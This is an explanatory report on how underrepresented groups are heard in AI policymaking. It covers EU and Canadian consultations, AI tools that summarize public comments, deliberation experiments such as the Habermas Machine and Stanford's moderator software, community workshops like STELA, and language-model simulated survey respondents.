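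In 2024, the European Commission received almost 430 submissions for its code of practice on general-purpose AI models, which sets out how developers of these models can comply with the EU's AI Act. Nearly 1,000 people then joined the drafting process, from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere. The Commission also invited model developers to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, called this privileged access. The Commission held the workshops because the developers would have to follow the code.

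The first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The final code of July 2025 dropped it from the list of risks that developers must assess, which now names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must still consider risks to fundamental rights when looking for other systemic risks. The timing doesn't prove that the workshops caused the change, but a rejected tenant would have wanted to contest it.

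In September 2025 Canada appointed a task force to advise on its national AI strategy. Its members included major industry executives, according to The Logic. BetaKit's *Minister Evan Solomon reveals Canada's AI Task Force* reports that a public consultation would open on October 1 for Canadians who weren't on the task force. It lasted 30 days, and the government counted more than 11,300 participants. People answering its survey were given set questions, while task force members could submit reports under their own names. According to ISED, the innovation department, the task force delivered its reports and recommendations, and the strategy came out on June 4, 2026.

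### Who sits on Canada's National AI Council

That October, Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed a council to advise on how the strategy should develop. The Canadian Press' *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (2026) reports that he will help set the council's agenda, so its members have access to him that survey respondents don't.

The campaign AI by All objected to the membership of Canada's National AI Council in an open letter, *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*. The campaign argues that the council has no clearly designated representation from civil society, and that the announcement identifies no dedicated representation for Indigenous peoples, labor, disability communities or youth. It also says the 30-day consultation falls short of what public trust requires.

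The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 13 people and doesn't reserve a seat for any group. The campaign's claim is therefore literally correct, but the same claim would also be correct about business. Members' jobs are more informative. According to the affiliations in BetaKit's *Federal government launches new national AI council* (2026), eight of the 13 hold or have held senior positions in investment, banking, consulting or technology, including a co-founder of the internet company Cloudflare and the head of the national pension fund's investment arm. None of the listed affiliations is with a union, an Indigenous organization, a disability group or a youth group.

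The campaign's case is weaker if "civil society" means any non-profit, because Valérie Pisano runs Mila, a non-profit research institute, and Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, an AI safety non-profit. Neither organization exists to represent people harmed by AI systems. Readers also can't tell from members' affiliations whether any of them has a disability or grew up in a First Nation. Two members, Ajay Agrawal and Patrick Pichette, had already served on the task force.

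In November the government announced another council, on AI and culture, meant to help the government and the creative sector navigate AI (Canadian Heritage, *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council*, 2026). It has 14 members (Nichols, *Feds establish AI advisory council for culture*, 2026). As in Britain, this gave another hearing to the creative industries, which were already among the better organized groups that AI affects.

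### When an AI reads the comments

Canada's government used language models to help sort the 11,300 submissions to its consultation. At least seven US federal agencies report using AI to analyze comments. The software typically splits each comment into separate points, groups similar points and summarizes each group.

A harm that few people report can be lost at any of these steps. Suppose 12 of 10,000 commenters explain that screening reports mix up people with the same name. The software may group their comments with 900 complaints about out-of-date addresses under "concerns about accuracy". An official reading the summary learns that people worry about accuracy but misses a fault she could have ordered the companies to fix.

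*Democracy's Compression Problem* (Noveck, 2026) proposes that such summaries should be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, let officials trace each point back to the original comments, and let the people summarized contest the result. In the example, a link from "accuracy" to the underlying comments would help only if the official clicked on it. Letting the 12 tenants see how the software had filed their comments would probably work better, since they have a reason to check.

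Spangher and colleagues gave five language models 558 proposed rules and asked what commenters would say. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' points matched one that a human had made. About 60 percent of GPT-5 mini's points concerned procedure, compared with 16 percent of human points, and under 1 percent drew on personal experience, compared with 6 percent of human points. Telling a model to write as a labor union changed its stance more than its arguments. A model that summarizes comments may do much better, because it is given the real ones. The results are more worrying for a tenant who asks a chatbot to write her comment, because it may well leave out her own story. The models tested are older than the best ones available in late 2026.

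### An error about labor unions, and its correction

An earlier version of the DOCKET study used a faulty formula to measure how well models represented each group. The formula divided a group's share of all the human points a model matched by that group's share of all comments, and a result of 1 was supposed to mean fair treatment. Spangher and colleagues have since found that the formula makes unions look over-represented by a factor of two to four even when the matches within each rule are random, because it pools all the rules.

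This happens because models write about the same number of points for every rule, however many comments the rule received. Take two invented rules, and assume that each comment makes one point:

| | Small rule | Large rule | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human points | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| From unions | 10 | 18 | 28 (14%) |
| Points the model matches | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Of those, from unions | 5 | 1 | 6 (30%) |

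The model has no bias here. Unions made half the points on the small rule and a tenth of those on the large rule, and their share of the matches was the same in each case. Yet the pooled calculation gives 30 / 14, or about 2.1, because a point on the small rule was nine times as likely to be matched, and unions made a larger share of their points there than other commenters did. In the real data, unions often commented on aviation and workplace safety rules that drew few other comments.

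Spangher and colleagues confirmed the error by shuffling the group labels at random within each rule. This removed any real preference for unions, but the old formula still gave 2.75. The corrected method calculates how many matches each group would get by chance on each rule, adds these up, and divides the group's actual number of matches by the total. In the example, the number expected by chance is 5 + 1 = 6 and the model has 6, so the result is 1. Across all ten sets of results, the corrected figures for every group are between 0.97 and 1.04, with unions at 1.03.

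The correction rules out a large bias in whose points the models raise, but not a bias of a few percent. It also fits poorly with the paper's conclusion, which still says that models rarely raised the points made by unions, advocates or individuals.

A separate result, on how often models agree with each group, held up after the correction. When a model and a union addressed the same point, the model's output often disagreed with the union. Llama 3.3 70B's output, for example, agreed with unions 26 percent of the time and with government commenters 47 percent. This result is easy to misread, because other human commenters disagree with unions too. In one comparison using comments from other rules, people agreed with unions 14 percent of the time and with other groups 23 to 36 percent. Spangher and colleagues conclude in their appendix that model output sides with the typical commenter, but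 they had too few union comments for a proper comparison within each rule.

A summary that favors the typical commenter's view may already serve a small group badly. An agency choosing a summary tool could test for this by picking real harms that only a few comments mention and checking whether the summary includes them.

### Getting more from the people who don't reply

Paying people for their time removes the simplest obstacle to commenting. If a useful comment takes a tenant $50 worth of time, a city could pay 200 tenants for $10,000. But payment alone would also attract people who write anything to collect it. The city might do better to pay tenants for an hour's conversation in which a staff member writes down what happened to them, though staff would still have to find those tenants.

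Outreach of this kind depends on officials who want it. Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026) draws on interviews with eight British civil servants and engagement practitioners. Most described a culture in which officials fear opening their work to public and media scrutiny, and they saw budgets and time as a sign of how much senior leaders cared. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that a guide to good outreach won't help much in a department where officials feel safer running a consultation that attracts little attention.

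Funded advocates address the shortage of expertise. Carpenter and colleagues suggest legal help and subsidies for poorer organizations, since technical skill seemed to explain much of wealthier organizations' advantage. Limits on campaign donations would probably do little at this stage. California's electricity and gas regulator already has a publicly funded office that argues for customers. The regulator can also order utilities to pay the costs of consumer groups that contribute substantially to a decision, but the groups get the money afterwards, so they need some to begin with. Nobody has tested whether such funding would change AI rules, and an advocate may not speak for the worst-off members of a group.

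Weighing reasons instead of counting letters is the easiest remedy, and it protects a small group from being outnumbered. But it can favor people who are good at writing reasons. Tran and colleagues excluded submissions of less than two pages to find substantial comments. That was sensible for a study of citations, but it removed 10,452 of 13,698 comments, including 8,327 from individuals. An agency with the same filter would miss a tenant's 90-word comment about a stranger who shares her name. To avoid this, the agency would have to look for new facts in short comments as well as long ones, and publish an answer to each distinct harm, however few people reported it.

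If Fan and Yao are right that most of the inequality comes earlier, the notice also needs to be improved. A notice worded "Comments are invited on the draft Automated Screening Rule" will reach the software companies' lawyers. One worded "Section 14 would let landlords reject you over a case you won" is more likely to get tenants' attention, provided somebody sends it to them.

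## Running discussions in which less powerful participants are heard

Suppose a tenant does see the notice about Section 14 and agrees to discuss the rule. She joins a weekend video call with nine strangers, several of them landlords. The organizer has already chosen the question, the reading and the other people in her group, and any of these choices can leave her with little influence. She might also say nothing. *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?* (Kim, 2025) analyzed a 2021 Deliberative Poll of young Americans in which 61 of 589 participants never spoke on the first day.

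### Before anyone speaks

The organizers of Meta's 2023 forum set an agenda of 38 proposals about how chatbots should deal with their users, with arguments for and against, and an advisory committee vetted the briefing materials. A tenant whose landlord consults a chatbot isn't the chatbot's user, so a complaint from her would have had no obvious place on the agenda. Chang and colleagues report that each group could put questions to experts, but its members had to agree on them. One worried person in a group of ten would have had to persuade the others that her question was worth the time.

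Organizers can involve affected people earlier, while the agenda is being set. EU-CIEMBLY, an EU-funded project on making citizens' assemblies more inclusive, ran a local pilot in Colchester, England, that ended in early 2026. Affected communities shaped the agenda from the outset, according to *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026), an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

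The project's policy brief makes eight recommendations. It recommends that organizers keep working on inclusion after recruitment, with childcare, transport, digital training and regular check-ins. Its central idea is intersectionality, meaning that disadvantages combine. For example, a deaf migrant may need someone who knows a foreign sign language, in which case neither the usual translator nor the usual sign-language interpreter can help.

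The right support depends on the group. When the research organization NatCen worked with the housing charity Shelter, it arranged back-up locations from which homeless people could join Zoom calls. Payment also needs some thought, because a participant who receives benefits could be worse off if the benefits agency counts the fee she is paid for taking part as income.

Live translation costs money, and *Addressing Power Imbalances in Deliberation* (Obuobi, 2025) points out that it can also slow a conversation down. The paper suggests letting people who are less fluent in the main language talk among themselves first.

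### Speaking time and the voting rule

The best-known experiment on who gets to talk concerns gender. *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012) put 470 people into 94 groups of five at two sites in the US. It randomly varied the number of women in each group and whether the group decided by majority or unanimously. The groups discussed how to share out money that members would earn in a later task, then voted by secret ballot. Each person had a separate microphone track, so the researchers could measure everyone's share of the talking, which would be 20 percent if all five spoke equally.

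| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

In a typical 25-minute discussion under majority rule, a lone woman spoke for a little over three minutes and each man for about five and a half. When the decision had to be unanimous, a lone woman spoke for about four and a half minutes. Karpowitz and colleagues argue that this is because a group that needs every vote can't ignore anyone, so people expect to hear from each member.

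But unanimity also helped men when they were outnumbered. A lone man among four women did 29 percent of the talking under unanimity, compared with 18 percent under majority rule. If the same holds for other groups, a unanimity rule would help a lone landlord among tenants as well as a lone tenant among landlords, and the landlord could then block any change.

After the discussion, members who had talked more were more often named as the person who had influenced the group most. In the researchers' model, someone who did 20 percent of the talking could expect about 50 percent more nominations than someone who did 13 percent. This doesn't prove that talking more creates influence, since some people may have talked more because others already deferred to them. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, found that interruptions are a likely mechanism. Under majority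 rule, outnumbered women received more negative than positive interruptions, and then both they and others saw them as less influential.

The experiment had between six and ten groups in each condition. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the women in groups of three women and two men still spoke much less than the men under majority rule. All the participants were white, because the researchers didn't have enough groups to study race as well. The results are therefore only suggestive for claimants in discussions with caseworkers.

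A Deliberative Poll also gives organizers less chance to protect outnumbered people through the voting rule, because it ends with a private survey and the group doesn't need anyone's consent. An organizer could still protect them by letting each member ask the experts one question that the rest of the group can't block.

### Spreading people out or seating them together

An organizer with 20 claimants and 20 discussion groups could put one claimant in every group. Everybody would hear from a claimant, but each claimant would be as isolated as the lone woman in the experiment. Putting four claimants in each of five groups would give them company but leave the other 15 groups without a claimant.

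In 2001, Australian organizers held a Deliberative Poll on reconciliation with Indigenous Australians, who made up about 2.5 percent of the population. Most randomly formed groups would have had no Indigenous member, so the organizers placed randomly selected Indigenous participants in half of the groups. They had also held separate regional meetings beforehand, which they used to identify workable policies and help write the poll questions.

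Obuobi reports that policy positions differed more in groups with Indigenous members than in those without, and that the organizers concluded a critical mass of disempowered people adds value. This suggests that the seating plan affected the discussion, but not that the results came closer to what Indigenous Australians wanted. The regional meetings may have mattered as much as the seating, because they affected the questions all the groups discussed.

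### Meeting separately first

Those regional meetings are an example of enclave deliberation, in which people with less power discuss an issue among themselves. Suppose five claimants meet a week before the main event, and three discover that they all lost payments because their employers never issue payslips. Each had thought it was bad luck. They can now describe a pattern to the caseworkers, and each knows that the other two will back her up.

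The gender experiment offers some support for this. Women talked longer in all-women groups than in mixed groups where women were the majority, while men did not benefit from being among men. *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity* (2016) concludes from research and practice that well-run enclaves can increase excluded people's participation and influence when the enclaves are one stage of a larger conversation.

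A common worry is that members of like-minded groups reinforce each other's mistakes. Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund note in *Talking with like-minded people* that such groups can become more extreme, but may also help people who find political disagreement hard to face. A group made up only of disadvantaged people can still include people who disagree. In 2006, organizers in Silicon Valley set up a panel on wireless internet access whose members each belonged to at least one disadvantaged group, such as old, disabled or low-income people. According to Obuobi, the members came to see themselves as representing underserved communities, but were different enough to avoid groupthink. They questioned experts and agreed on clear recommendations.

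EU-CIEMBLY is testing a similar model with people across Europe whose housing is insecure. If such an enclave discussed tenant screening, its members would still need a chance to put their case to landlords and software companies, who wouldn't have heard their arguments.

### Software as the moderator

In a mixed group, a good facilitator can help people who aren't practiced at formal argument be heard. Obuobi recommends encouraging stories and personal testimony, since educated professionals often dominate when only formal argument counts. EU-CIEMBLY similarly asks facilitators to value different ways of communicating, notice who has power in the room and examine their own assumptions. But a large event needs dozens of facilitators, and they vary in skill.

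Stanford's online platform, which ran the small groups at Meta's 2023 forum, uses software instead. Participants press a button to join a speaking queue, and each turn lasts up to 45 seconds, as Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020) explains. The platform prompts people who haven't spoken and asks the group when to move on. It also transcribes the conversation and scores it for offensive language. If a score is high, the platform asks the listeners whether the speaker said something offensive, and cuts the speaker off for a few minutes if most say yes.

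The outcome of a vote to silence a speaker depends on who is in the group. Nine people who have never lost a benefit payment could silence a claimant who swears while describing how she lost hers, yet allow a remark that insults only her. Ashish Goel, one of the platform's designers, acknowledges that a human moderator can read body language and sense undercurrents that a chatbot misses.

A queue stops anyone from talking for ten minutes straight, but people still have to ask to join it. Kim's study used the platform's records of 116 groups of about ten people. Men spoke 34 percent longer than women on the first day and 54 percent longer on the second. White participants spoke 22 and 27 percent longer than participants of color on those days, and people educated beyond college level spoke longer than undergraduates. Participants with less education were much more likely to stay silent on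 the first day, although those who spoke talked slightly longer than undergraduates. Most participants came through colleges, and even the less educated ones had mostly started a college course, so the gaps might be larger at an event that included many people who left school at sixteen.

So the prompts don't produce equal speaking time, though they may reduce the gap. *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, describes a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned 671 people to online groups moderated by the software, online groups with human moderators, or in-person groups with human moderators. Everyone got the same briefing and could question experts. Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* reports that opinions on drugs and fuel taxes moved the same way in all three settings, but average opinions can do so even if different people do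 the talking. Automated moderation cost considerably less, which makes it attractive to organizers who want to hold many discussions.

### Does the group move towards its privileged members?

People who talk more may not get their way, so Kim compared each group's average opinion before and after the discussion and checked whether it had moved towards the opinion its more advantaged members started with. If advantage made no difference, this should happen about half the time. It happened in 48 to 58 percent of cases across 11 definitions of advantage, based on gender, race and education.

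The highest figure, 118 of 204 cases, was for white men educated beyond a bachelor's degree. If the cases were independent, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 3 percent of the time. But the cases weren't independent, because the same groups discussed several issues, and with 11 definitions of advantaged participants, one was likely to stand out by chance. Kim reasonably concludes that advantaged participants' opinions didn't necessarily sway the others.

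Evidence from other settings is less comforting. Kim cites research on unstructured public discussions in sub-Saharan Africa, where well-educated leaders strongly influenced less educated people. In another study Kim cites, jurors of color changed their minds more often than white jurors. In a third study, people gave identical arguments less authority when they seemed to come from a woman. Briefings, trained moderators and private surveys may prevent some of this.

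Kim's measure can also miss a claimant's silence. If the only claimant in a group says nothing, nobody hears about the missing payslips, and the group's opinion may not move in any direction.

### When users and non-users move closer together

Meta's 2023 forum is another rough test. Before the discussions, people who hadn't used chatbots were generally more cautious than those who had, and much less willing to let chatbots be offensive. Chang and colleagues found that the two groups had generally moved towards each other by the end.

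This shows that both users and non-users changed their views, but their influence may still have been unequal. Suppose support for a proposal falls from 70 to 65 percent among users and rises from 40 to 60 percent among non-users. The two groups are now closer, but non-users have moved four times as far. Even equal movement wouldn't prove equal influence, because one side might have had the better argument.

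The discussion may not have caused the change. Everyone also read the same briefing and heard the same experts, which could have changed their views. Between the two surveys, the share of participants who had used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the country, so some may have changed their minds after trying one.

Stanford could learn more by comparing groups, as the Australian organizers did. If the software had assigned groups at random, and users who sat with six non-users ended up more cautious than users who sat with two, that would be good evidence that the non-users had influenced them. Whether someone uses a chatbot is also a poor guide to their power in a discussion. A student who uses ChatGPT every day may have less standing than a retired judge who has never used it.

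### The Habermas Machine

An AI system can also take over the job of finding something a group agrees on. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built one named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with over 5,000 people in the UK, usually in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. Each round went as follows:

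1. Participants privately wrote their opinions, in 10 to 200 words.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements from them.
3. A second model predicted how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system combined the rankings, counting each person equally, to choose which drafts to show.
4. Participants ranked those statements, and then wrote criticisms of the winner.
5. The system used the criticisms to write new versions, which participants ranked again.

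Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the prospect of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the AI is better than professional mediators. Outside readers found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

Writing in private helps people with less power because nobody can interrupt them. But four landlords who rank the same draft first will still outvote one tenant. The criticism stage gives her another chance, since the landlords may accept a version that answers her objection.

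Tessler and colleagues measured this by converting each text into numbers and placing it on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with a proposal. On average, 29 percent of a divided group held the minority view. On a scale where the minority's position is 0 and the majority's is 100, the first statements were at about 71, matching the majority's share of the group. The statements revised after the criticisms were at about 64, so the minority had somewhat more weight in the final text than its share of the group would give it.

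But opinions still moved towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. If everyone had been equally likely to switch sides, the minority would have grown more often, because the majority had more people who could switch. The majority may have had better arguments. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups moved towards it because they had seen more statements on its side.

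"Minority" here means whoever was outnumbered on a question, which could be landlords or tenants. A statement's position on the line doesn't show whether it includes the minority's reasons. For example, "Landlords should use screening reports with care" might fall near the middle without mentioning that the reports mix up people who share a name.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* raises a further fairness problem, which is that the model may mispredict the rankings of people who come from underrepresented groups, write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. The system would then count their votes equally but get them wrong. Participants can correct some of these errors when they rank the statements themselves, but they can only rank the drafts the system has shown them. The essay suggests that designers could give minorities extra weight when combining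 the rankings, or account for predictions being less certain for some people.

Other critics object to the goal. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* argues that the design overvalues agreement, keeps participants apart and reduces their role to supplying and rating opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's related argument that Habermas himself didn't think discussion should be organized to produce consensus. Keeping participants apart matters particularly for underorganized groups. Five tenants who might decide to start a tenants' union if they talked to each other may never learn each other's names if they write separately to a machine.

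Tessler and colleagues reply to part of this. They say that a statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. They also accept that the system can't check facts, and that people lose the chance to build relationships when mediation is private.

The Habermas Machine's results may not carry over to an ordinary chatbot asked to summarize a meeting. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that language models' summaries tend to underrepresent minority positions. The people whose views the Habermas Machine summarized could object, which is the safeguard Noveck proposes for summaries of public comments.

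Satisfaction is a weak test of such tools because it mostly reflects how the majority feels. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls instead for testing the quality of the deliberation, and for methods that avoid false consensus.

### Assemblies closer to the people affected

All these methods begin with an organizer inviting people to a discussion. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and Ugandan Women in AI, wants communities to hold their own assemblies. It proposes making these assemblies and global citizen deliberation a central part of international AI governance. It also wants everyone affected by a community's decisions about AI to inform those decisions. In September 2026 it scheduled workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for running the assemblies.

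A community that organizes its own assembly can choose the question, which Meta's participants couldn't do. Tenants could begin with screening reports and talk in their own language among people they know. But it is hard to get an answer from a government or an AI company that didn't ask for their views. EU-CIEMBLY's brief recommends mechanisms to make sure assemblies' recommendations reach the relevant policymakers, but policymakers can still ignore what they receive.

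Somebody also has to book the hall, find an interpreter and follow up afterwards. A toolkit makes this easier for a neighborhood that already has a tenants' association, but many of the people with the most at stake have no such group. The brief therefore also asks for steady core funding for civil society organizations that work with people facing several disadvantages at once.

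## Advocates, community workshops and simulated respondents as substitutes for absent groups

Tenants without an association and claimants who can't give up a weekend will often be missing from a discussion, however carefully the organizer runs it. The organizer may then look for a substitute, such as an advocacy group that speaks for them or a workshop with a few dozen people in a similar position. Researchers and companies have also begun asking language models to answer as members of a group would.

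Readers can compare these substitutes by asking who authorized them, what knowledge they draw on, whom they leave out, and how the people they stand in for can correct them.

| | Advocacy group | Workshop | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorized it | Its members or donors, but not the wider group | The organizer, who picks people to speak for themselves | Nobody in the group |
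| What it knows | Many cases, plus law and policy | What the participants have lived through | Patterns in text, much of it by outsiders |
| Whom it leaves out | Often the group's worst-off members | People the recruiter can't reach or understand | People with unusual combinations of answers |
| How the group can correct it | Members can complain or leave | Participants can object if they see the results | Only if somebody asks real members |

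### Do advocates neglect their own worst-off members?

Most members of a tenants' union already rent a home. A woman who is sleeping on a friend's sofa because every landlord has refused her over a screening report may never have joined. The union could want to help her and still spend most of its time on rent increases.

Dara Strolovitch, a political scientist, tested whether this happens in national politics. As Strolovitch explains in *Thinking Intersectionally about the Relationship between Economic and Political Power*, she surveyed 286 American organizations in 2000 that spoke for women, people of color or people on low incomes, and interviewed officers at 40 of them. She asked each organization how active it had been on four issues, from 1 (not active) to 5 (very active). The issues depended on whom the organization represented:

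| Whom the issue affects | Women's organizations | Economic justice organizations |
|---|---|---|
| The whole population | Social Security | Social Security |
| Most of the group, about equally | Violence against women | Welfare reform |
| A better-off part of the group | Affirmative action in higher education | Minimum wage |
| A worse-off part of the group | Welfare reform | Public funding for reproductive health services |

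A large majority of the organizations were significantly less active on the issue affecting a worse-off part of their group than on the one affecting a better-off part. This held even when the neglected issue affected more people, and also after Strolovitch controlled for other possible causes.

The most extreme result came from the economic justice organizations. Only 8 of 66 had done anything about public funding for reproductive health services, and the average score across all 66 was 1.16 out of 5. If the 58 inactive organizations all scored 1, the eight active ones averaged only about 2.3.

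The interviews suggest that one reason is that officers tended to assume some other organization would deal with such an issue, or that gains on their main issues would trickle down. One director said his organization's focus "has been on economic questions", although whether a poor woman can afford contraception is an economic question. Another described occasionally signing on to "other people's stuff". Reproductive rights groups were somewhat more active on public funding, but they put more effort into late-term abortion and insurance coverage. A disabled tenant could be neglected in a similar way if the housing group and the disability group each consider her the other's responsibility.

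Organizations were somewhat more likely to work in coalitions on these issues, but they committed less money and energy to those coalitions than to their other coalitions.

In the survey, officers rated their own organizations, which probably made neglected issues look less neglected. Strolovitch also chose the issues, and some anti-poverty groups may have avoided reproductive health because it includes abortion, but that can't explain why women's organizations did more on college admissions than on welfare. The data are old and American, but according to Strolovitch's later *Intersectional Advocacy and Activism in Time and Under Stress*, a large body of research has since found the same bias.

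Advocates are still worth consulting despite this bias, but it is a reason to question them more closely. Many do try to correct it. Scholars Strategy Network's *Can Advocacy Groups Speak for the Most Disadvantaged?*, a short account of the same research, lists some of their methods, including rules that move worse-off members' issues up the agenda, close ties with local groups, and leaders from the most disadvantaged parts of the membership. An AI developer consulting a tenants' union could ask what it did last year for people who can't get a tenancy. If it did very little, the union may still be able to refer the developer to a night shelter that sees these people every day.

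### STELA: 44 people and 38 rules

A workshop can consult members of a group directly instead of through an advocate. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind did this for chatbots. Between December 2022 and March 2023, the researchers held eight online focus groups with 44 people in the United States: 12 women, 9 Latino people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. Each participant received $150.

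The process had four stages:

1. Four experts on abusive speech, one for each community, listed themes such as common stereotypes. The researchers used a language model to generate conversations on these themes, and picked ones that were neither plainly harmless nor very offensive.
2. Participants rated the chatbot's replies, discussed them for 90 minutes with a professional moderator, and rated them again.
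3. Two researchers turned the participants' comments into rules and merged similar ones, which left 38.
4. Four outside experts checked the rules against what participants had said.

In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked about scholarships. The chatbot replied that after five years in the industry, the engineer was no longer underprivileged. Participants objected that the chatbot had jumped to a conclusion and that its answer might discourage someone from applying. In another conversation, the chatbot explained the shortage of African Americans in technology by their lack of access to computers and the internet. A participant said this was partly correct but ignored the poorer services states provide to Black schools.

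Bergman and colleagues sorted the rules by theme and compared them with published rules for three chatbots: Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's own Sparrow, and Meta's Llama 2. These are some of the themes:

| Share of rules about | STELA | Claude (2023) | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Impartiality | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Being helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
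| Humility | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

The developers had focused on what a chatbot must not say. Participants cared more about whether it treated cultures evenly, cited its sources and avoided guessing who they were.

It is harder to tell whether these concerns came from being marginalized. No comparison group of, say, white men discussed the same conversations, and they might also have asked for sources and impartiality. The choice of conversations also affected what participants raised. People who spend 90 minutes discussing stereotypes are unlikely to bring up medical privacy, so the absence of rules about human rights doesn't mean participants thought human rights were unimportant.

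The researchers required fluent English, which excluded Latino people who speak only Spanish. They also recruited by identity rather than experience, so it is unclear whether any of the 44 participants had lost a flat or a benefit payment because of software. Participants had some chance to correct the organizers. In each community's first session, the moderator asked what was missing from the themes, and the researchers used the answers to prepare the second. But the outside experts, rather than the participants, checked the finished rules.

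Bergman and colleagues do not report training any model on the rules, and they leave open whether community rules would reduce harm better than a developer's own. Peter and Devlin note that general rules, such as not pretending to know the user personally, may not suit every use of a chatbot. A benefits chatbot, for instance, may have to know a lot about a claimant.

### Workshops on narrower questions

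Workshops about a single kind of harm can produce more specific findings. In a 2023 study by Vinitha Gadiraju and colleagues, 56 people with disabilities, in 19 focus groups, asked a chatbot questions about disability. They rarely called its answers openly offensive, but they recognized subtler stereotypes from their own lives, such as the disabled person whose main role is to inspire others, or who waits for an able-bodied rescuer. A filter for toxic language would probably miss most of these. Participants suggested training the model on better material about disability, but the study focused on identifying harms, and the researchers did not retrain the model.

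*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes Samiksha, a test for health chatbots that researchers built in India. Members of marginalized communities help collect the data, and they work with health practitioners to shape the categories and judgments used for scoring. Unlike a list of rules, the test can be run again on each new model without another meeting, but a developer can still release a model that scores badly.

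Some of the clearest evidence on people whom public agencies judge with software comes from child welfare. Ajmani and colleagues cite work by Stapleton and others in which parents helped design algorithms that predict risks to children. The parents gave the researchers a fuller understanding of where the algorithms might fail. Parents can't fully substitute for their children, since a child and a parent under investigation may want different things. Mihalcea and colleagues want agencies to involve foster youth themselves, and to start from the problem instead of assuming that AI is the solution.

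The timing of a workshop affects how much participants can change. If an agency has already bought the software, they can comment on its wording but have little chance to ask for more caseworkers instead. In *Come to us first* (2024), members of community organizations asked for community-led projects that start with a relationship. Ajmani and colleagues cite a review that found numerous projects where researchers had tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them. Participants in such a project may have no influence even if attendance is excellent.

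### How a language model answers as a member of a group

Simulation, which researchers call silicon sampling, uses a language model's answers in place of those from recruited people. Suppose an agency wants to know whether claimants would rather hear from a caseworker or a chatbot. It tells the model to answer as a 42-year-old woman who receives benefits, lives in a small town and left school at sixteen, then gives it the question and the possible answers. It repeats this with a few hundred other descriptions and adds up the replies.

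The prompt in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) had four parts: an instruction, a description of the simulated person, up to three of that person's earlier answers, and the next question. The earlier answers are meant to keep someone who says she distrusts the government from praising it two questions later.

*AI-generated survey data* summarizes an early test of simulated respondents by Argyle and colleagues, who gave the 2020 model GPT-3 the backgrounds of real American voters. Its predictions correlated with their actual votes at 0.90 to 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match, but it predicted independents' votes poorly.

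In a later study, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans, had a model answer survey questions as each of them, and compared its answers with the person's own. According to *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), the interviews lasted two hours and the model reached 85 percent "normalized accuracy", a measure that adjusts for how often people repeat their own answers. For example, if people give the same answer on 80 percent of questions when asked again, and the model matches 68 percent of their original answers, its normalized accuracy is 68 / 80, or 85 percent.

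This is the best evidence in favor of simulation, but it doesn't help much with absent groups, because a claimant who has sat through a two-hour interview is no longer absent. The method might save her from coming back for every new question, and she could check a few of the model's predictions and correct them. For people nobody has interviewed, the model has to work from a short description and whatever it learned from text.

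### Errors that fall on small groups

Models seem to do best on questions that pollsters ask all the time. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that simulated answers came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but were up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. (Their firm, Verasight, sells surveys of real people.) Whether a chatbot should advise stopping a benefit payment is a new question, and few pollsters have put it to claimants.

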